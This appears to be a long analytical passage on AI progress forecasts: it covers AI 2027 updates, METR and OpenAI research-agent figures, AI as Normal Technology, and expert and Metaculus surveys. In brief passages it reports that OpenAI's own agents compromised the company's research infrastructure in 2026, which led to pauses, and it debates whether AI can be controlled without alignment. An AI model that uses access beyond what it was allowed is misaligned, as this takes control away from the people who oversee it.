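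Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A cruder comparison puts it roughly on schedule. If algorithms account for half of progress, as *AI 2027* assumed, its published multipliers imply an overall speed-up of 1.25 in early 2026 and 2 in January 2027, so 1.7 would fit the autumn of 2026. Even that would be faster than the group's summer estimate, which had events moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

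The forecasters' own model had not expected this. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. After such a surprise, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose that METR's findings would point to a speed-up that large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then raise her estimate to 20%:

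0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

If she thinks a false result of this kind would occur only 2% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two careful readers can draw different conclusions from one surprising report. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in their model and found several possible faults but no firm explanation.

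They also used several other methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Assume that staff-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Assume that each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
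| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them, so an error in either could make several dates too early. Davidson's model applies only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, which sceptics doubt.

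Lifland and colleagues got the February date by filtering the many possible histories that the AI Futures Model produces, each with different settings. They left the settings as they were, discarded the histories that didn't match the 1.7 estimate and checked when the others reached the milestone. But few histories matched, and in the middle one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Some of these histories may therefore match the estimate for the wrong reason, which would make them a poor guide to 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had been growing more slowly in the histories that remained.

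After weighing all this, every member of the group thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

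How much people changed their minds in November depended partly on what they had expected. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration, so he changed his mind much less. He wrote in thezvi that anyone who needed a major update had probably made a mistake earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

All the new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although OpenAI had slowed some of its work that summer. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical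 hacking abilities.

OpenAI reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new controls block one use of computing power, researchers will find others. A pause for one model may therefore delay that model without doing much to slow research as a whole.

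Company leaders also called for a slower pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal on 12 September. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Anthropic nevertheless finished training the last of its three unreleased models in September or October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

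The condition behind the 2027 forecasts seems to hold so far. A two-week pause can delay a milestone by about two weeks, or less if the chips go to other useful work, so it would not excuse a forecast that was a year early. A lasting agreement between the leading companies to pause could. Anyone checking these forecasts should decide now how long and how broad a pause must be to count, because otherwise it will be easy to blame a missed date on whatever pauses have happened by then.

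### More help, but only slightly faster progress at OpenAI

Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled on research tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that between August and October the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

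Researchers were also using agents much more. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October came to $2,400 a day, up 62% in a month. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported that one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents now solved many of them.

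Yet the models were improving only slightly faster. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the company's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimated that frontier models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the faster rate shortens the doubling time from about 4.3 months to 3.7.

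At first sight this conflicts with METR's findings at Anthropic, but the comparisons are different.

| Models measured | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, since October 2025 | Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
| All developers' | The earlier pace, with all developers included | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's best, since August 2025 | Epoch's estimate for the whole frontier since late 2024 | 1.2 |

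A company that starts behind and catches up will speed up a lot compared with its own past, even if the frontier moves at a steady rate. The baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of progress had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch's baseline of 14 points a year includes much of the period in which those models spread, so a further acceleration has to be larger to stand out. The period measured for OpenAI also includes its summer pause.

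There may still be a real difference between the companies. OpenAI expected progress to accelerate less than its measures of code and agent use, because the work AI can't do becomes the bottleneck and experiments still need computing power. Its researchers said choosing good ideas is one thing people still do better, and they credited people with all the core ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had supplied key insights. This suggests AI is starting to contribute ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with the filtered model runs, in which AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September.

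OpenAI's claim in September to have built an "automated research intern" needs similar care. The company said the system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that is useful on a three-day project with supervision can still fail most one-day tasks without it.

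### Half the time or four times in five

Naam thinks forecasters have paid too much attention to benchmarks. He found that the 80% horizon (the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time) predicted from the capability index was 33 times what OpenAI's agents managed in real work. For Google's agents the factor was 41, and for the original *AI 2027* forecast it was over 100. A 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

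OpenAI's figures seem to show rapid improvement, but they refer to longer tasks and lower success rates. To estimate results for shorter tasks and higher success rates, the table fits METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The calculation is rough, and the last column is especially uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it.

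| 2026 | Success at 2 to 4 hours | Success at 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace the AI Futures Project had assumed. The 80% horizon hardly moved, and its October value matches Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so both optimists and sceptics can cite OpenAI's data in support of their views.

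The relevant horizon depends on how people use the agents. An expert who can recognise a bad result in a few minutes may save a lot of time with an agent that succeeds half the time, especially if she runs several at once. That could be enough to speed up research today. But a company that relied on automated researchers alone would need AI that is reliable or catches its own mistakes. So Naam's figures are stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than against METR's claim that AI is already helping.

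OpenAI reports success on the tasks its researchers chose to give the agents, and that choice changed during the year. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, and understate it if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks every few months would help to separate these effects.

### Money, staff and AI

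Progress can also accelerate because companies spend more. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI.

This challenges METR's guess of 80%, although the two findings may overlap. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can also hire more researchers, pay for more training data or set aside more chips for experiments. These inputs were already growing, so they can explain an acceleration only if their growth sped up or they became more productive.

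The answer depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. When an OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents in a day, an economist can record that as spending on computing power, while METR can record the resulting progress as due to AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because money is limited. Progress could keep accelerating after budgets stop growing quickly if agents become better at research for the same price, but it should slow along with budget growth if the gains come mainly from spending more.

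### Which disagreements new evidence could settle

Some of the November disputes would shrink if everyone measured the same thing. Others concern facts that nobody outside the companies can check yet.

| Question | Source of the disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up 1.9, 1.4 or 1.2 times? | Mostly different models and baselines | One index with the same dates for every company |
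| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Facts, and partly how to classify spending on agents | Figures for staff, experiments and agent use over time |
| How long a task can AI do? | Mostly different tasks and success rates | Results on real work at both 50% and 80% |
| Is dependable performance improving slowly? | Facts | The same set of real tasks, repeated over several months |
| Will AI research be automated in 2027? | Facts about the future, and judgement about bottlenecks | Signs that AI can choose good research ideas without help |

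The last question will probably take longest to answer, but the forecasts allow an early check. In the filtered model runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. If people at the leading companies still supply most of the important ideas after that month, that would count against the idea that a speed-up of 1.7 meant AI already had a researcher's judgement, but it would not refute the group's broader forecast for 2027.

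## AI as Normal Technology: the forecast of slow change

*AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed it treat the automation of AI research as the decisive event. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the slow part comes afterwards, because people will take decades to put AI to use. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

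*AI as Normal Technology* predicts a median outcome, without giving probabilities or a dated story. The *AI 2027* team has often asked the essay's writers what the world will look like in 2027. Their commentary on the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), answers that it will look pretty much like 2025. The guide declines to describe 2035 or 2045 because its writers think people and institutions can still bring about very different futures.

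### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*

| Stage | Example from software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Research, and feedback from real use |
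| Products | Coding agents | Turning a model's abilities into something people can rely on |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of using agents work | The time people need to learn and change habits |
| Adaptation | Each team has its own custom software, perhaps written in-house | Reorganising companies, professions and laws |

Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. His main example is the switch from steam to electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first swapped the engine for an electric generator and gained little. Electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, and the large gains came when owners used this to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring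 workers.

The example shows that a better technology can disappoint for a long time if everything around it stays the same. It is weaker evidence for how long AI will take, because a capable enough AI could help reorganise the office that uses it, whereas electricity could not help redesign a factory.

### Reliability and control

Adoption should be slowest where mistakes can hurt people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's position as being that safety worries could delay the use of AI for a very long time, maybe decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point to medicine. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional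 codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from leaving the decision to AI.

It is hard to tell from test scores whether an AI is ready for such work. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at seven of ten kinds of task and always fail at the other three, in which case a company can use it for the seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would give it about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting the same job right five days in a row. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

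His team therefore measured reliability separately, testing whether agents behave consistently, handle small changes, detect their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. Similarly, OpenAI's figures for real research tasks imply that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time hardly changed between March and October 2026.

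Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. More and more jobs would consist of supervising AI. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They also argue that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard and doesn't require first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to share its developers' intentions. OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure suggests that control is harder than they think, although one company's failure doesn't show that it is impossible.

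### What the forecast assumes

The forecast depends on adoption setting the pace of change, however capable AI becomes. This is plausible as long as AI does only part of a job and people do the rest. The assumption would fail for an AI that could join a company like a new employee, learn the job and handle the exceptions, because the company would not have to reorganise around it.

The forecast also depends on limits outside the laboratory slowing AI research. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra restates the argument using the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. On this argument, developers have to wait for such systems to encounter real problems they can learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the Second Thoughts blog, reads the essay as claiming that each round of AI progress must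 wait for the previous one to be widely deployed. It also mentions an objection: an AI that becomes superhuman at coding may pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields without much feedback.

This second assumption looks weakest inside the AI companies. They can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators, as OpenAI's researchers already do. Narayanan replies that "AI that builds its successor" could describe very different achievements. It might mean an automated search that tries small design changes and keeps whatever works, which computers have done for years, or replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects AI to improve quickly where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, but nobody has a clear test for creativity.

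He adds that even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but little reason to expect it in accounting or law, where most of the work already happens on a computer.

### What would count against it

The plainest test of the normal technology view is whether strong AGI arrives within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans. They accept that if it arrives that soon, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. According to a contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal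 assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's agents, which still fail at many research tasks when left alone, don't meet that description.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that a good team of forecasters with simple tools is already nearly as accurate as the available evidence allows, whereas in chess, enormous amounts of calculation improve play. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and isn't fixed by biology. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can use the best AI should rarely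 lose to it. A fair contest would have to specify the team's tools in advance.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs

Both sides can find support in the adoption figures. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, quotes the essay's figures that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day.

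Use of those models then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, because users no longer had to select them from a menu. Spending has also grown much faster than the 2024 figures for working hours would suggest. OpenAI's annualised revenue, for example, grew about tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Customers don't increase their spending that quickly on something they barely use, but a company can pay for agents long before it has reorganised its work enough to benefit much.

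Narayanan's best argument about productivity concerns bottlenecks. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of the original time, so the engineer does about 1.4 times as much work. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.5. The limit disappears if AI also learns to do the other two thirds, as *AI 2027* predicts.

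Employment in several occupations exposed to AI has held up so far, according to Narayanan. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years. The number of translators has remained roughly stable, even though machine translation came close to human quality almost ten years ago. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs of software engineers that companies had blamed on AI, and found that every company they examined was under financial pressure. But these figures are mostly totals for whole occupations, which can stay level while employers hire fewer beginners.

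The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan list his reasons: average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will affect the economy gradually until strong AGI arrives. Since both forecasts predict fairly ordinary statistics for 2026, these figures hardly help anyone choose between them. They are mainly evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

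### How the authors have changed their case

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in a weaker form, saying that AI's benefits and risks materialise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome. They called this almost tautological, and wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That is sensible advice about any single product launch, but a thesis that no breakthrough can weaken isn't much of a forecast. Anyone who wants to test their view should therefore use their claim about how long the changes will take. In 2026 Narayanan still said decades, not months or years, when he spoke to Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

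They have also conceded some points. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later decided that it has a real cause. People started using the internet gradually, as computers and connections got cheaper, while a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and forces them to decide whether to use it. In May 2026 they criticised Google's claim that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, because the prompt was many thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they agreed there was growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

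Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improving AI has also shifted. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, possibly through self-improvement, and that he took the companies' plans seriously. He still held to the main claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

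Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson, who did not share their views on safety, that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about risk. Slow adoption protects jobs, but it doesn't protect anyone from a hacker, who can cause harm without first reforming an organisation. To protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery.

### Probabilities without a reference class

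In July 2024, before either essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questioned whether estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction should influence policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. No such class exists for extinction by AI. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, which some people have proposed as reference classes, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

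Forecasters can sometimes rely on a good theory when an event has no precedent. Scientists, for example, can estimate how often a large asteroid should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and politics, so forecasters have to use personal judgement. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, estimates of extinction risk ranged from nearly zero at the low end among superforecasters to 12% at the high end among AI experts.

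Track records can't show whose judgement to trust about very unlikely events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their average scores on a standard logarithmic scoring rule differ by about 0.01², or 0.0001. Chance variation in the average of N forecasts is about √(0.1/N), which falls to 0.0001 only when N reaches ten million. Telling the forecasters apart with confidence would take roughly a hundred million forecasts.

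None of this rules out forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of milestone forecasts, because someone who has predicted many milestones well has shown relevant skill. Their complaint is about how milestones are defined. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined this as passing graduate exams.

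The best reply to the argument about extinction is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose that a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The restriction is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%. If it doesn't state a probability, its judgement is harder to challenge. A reader commented below the essay that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be sure of the essay's other claims, that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse.

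Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a democratic state must justify limits on freedom to people who reasonably disagree, so those who want restrictions have to prove their case. This is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Their stronger point is that a number has no authority by itself and should come with the reasoning behind it, though a forecaster can give both.

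### What both groups signed

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop meant to identify strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, participants found none. Another attendee, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, then drafted a joint statement, which both groups of authors revised and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

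They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look basically the same at the start of that year. They thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. On policy, they agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, that companies should accept independent audits, and that governments need more technical expertise. They all thought that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

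Their differences mostly concern what happens later.

| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Route to strong AGI | It requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace | Progress accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research |
| Benchmarks | High scores don't mean that a job is easy to automate | Some, such as RE-Bench, are important evidence about AI research |
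| Failures at simple errands | Likely to last much longer than ten years | Plausibly fixed within five years, probably within ten |
| Human work | People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035 |
| Control of strong AGI | Controls other than alignment can manage it | Other controls will fail, so alignment is essential |

The agreement about 2029 may not have lasted. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed soon after moving their forecasts later. A year afterwards, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had brought their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have announced no similar change, so the two groups now seem to disagree about something anyone will be able to check within about two years.

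## Expert panels and forecasting platforms

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* each present the largely shared view of a few authors. Expert panels and forecasting websites instead ask many people who disagree and combine their answers into one forecast. The result depends on whom the organisers ask, how they define the event and how they combine the answers, and any of these choices can move a forecast date by years.

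The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who earned that title mainly by predicting world politics, and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and between them wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers.

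The method of combining forecasters' answers can change the headline figure. Suppose five people put the chance of some milestone by 2030 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The median is 10% and the mean is 33%, and a newspaper could report either as the group's view. The size of the two highest estimates hardly affects the median but strongly affects the mean.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

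In its first survey, the institute described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI could do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard research problems. Household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

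Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked another sample about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Klement, in the investor's newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that the sample included 52 AI experts, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups gave fairly similar answers, but AI experts and the public thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did. Klement also reports that only people from the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year, even in the rapid scenario.

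The institute originally asked forecasters what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, rather than how probable each scenario was. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), but the most likely share is 10%. Depending on how she reads the question, she could answer 10%, 20% or 26% with the same beliefs about AI.

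*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario, just as a prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but much less useful for judging how likely rapid progress is.

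The post's main objection was that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. Someone who expects AI to stagnate has no suitable option, and reading three ambitious descriptions might raise everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that such a person could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Later evidence partly supports both sides. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own, so the software part of the scenario no longer looks far off. The scenario's robots still look distant, since Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

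### What the panel's 2050 date means

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

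It is easy to quote 2050 and forget the condition. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

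The definition is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. An AI that could replace most lawyers, accountants and programmers but not good psychotherapists would not meet this definition. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires better performance but allows exceptions.

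The same experts expect large changes much sooner than 2050. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters put the date for that 50% chance at 2028, and the public put it at 2037. The experts also gave, on average, a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

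### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had 2,778 participants. Each participant gave three probabilities and a number of years for each, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

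Some participants estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others were asked about every *occupation*. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
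|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Yet even in the latest survey, the forecast date for occupations is 56 years later than the one for tasks. Both questions told people to "think feasibility, not adoption". This rules out the explanation given in the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability.

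Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about all occupations first had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

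Forecasts also depend on the form in which people give them. When people named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, their combined answer reached 50% in 34 years. The effect can be much larger for very small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

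AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to the task and occupation questions and showing how widely individuals disagree. Pooling prevents analysts from choosing whichever question gives the more convenient date. But it also produces a date for an event that nobody was asked about, so publishing the task and occupation results separately seems more informative.

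The sample is another limitation. Portfolio reports that 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey responded and that the analysis used 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. AI Impacts also published the results 21 months after collecting the answers, so they provide little evidence of how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

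### Metaculus and the effect of the milestone

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and revise their answer at any time, so its dates respond to news much faster than a survey's do. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes a finding by 80,000 Hours that the average Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five within four years, which put it at about 2030 as of 2025. The trend has since partly reversed. In July 2026, Metaculus's question list gave October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for "weakly general" AI.

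The weaker question requires one system to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one includes holding a long conversation as a test and assembling a complicated model car. Passing either set of tests is not the same as automating office work, and assembling the model car requires skill with physical objects, which the institute's definition leaves out.

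The table puts these milestones next to the one used by the AI Futures Project.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
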